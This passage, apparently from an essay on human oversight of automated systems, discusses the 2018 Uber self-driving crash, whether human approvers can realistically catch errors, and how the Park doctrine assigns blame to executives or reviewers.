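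A 2018 accident in Arizona partly fits her description. An Uber test car failed to recognize a woman walking a bicycle across the road, and it hit and killed her. Uber turned off the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. The driver was partly to blame, because investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had asked one person to stay alert for hours in a car that rarely needed help, and it had not supervised her properly.

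Approval is worth requiring only if the approver can realistically catch the mistake. The syrup company could have put the supplier change in a separate message, with the broker's missing licence at the top, and blocked the order until the head of quality answered. Employers could plant errors to test whether reviewers catch them, and Drapeau would do this under realistic time pressure. An employer that had never run such a test would have a weak case for blaming the reviewer. Bhandari's example is also a reason to have someone review several months of decisions together, since a person approving single items cannot do that.

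The *Park* doctrine offers some protection against Elish's problem because it directs blame towards the people with authority instead of those who happened to be nearest. In a large company, a prosecutor could charge the executive who assigned 60 approvals a week and allowed four minutes for them, rather than the reviewer. A two-person company doesn't have that separation between executive and reviewer. The head of quality may have agreed to the workload, and may be the only person left to blame for it.
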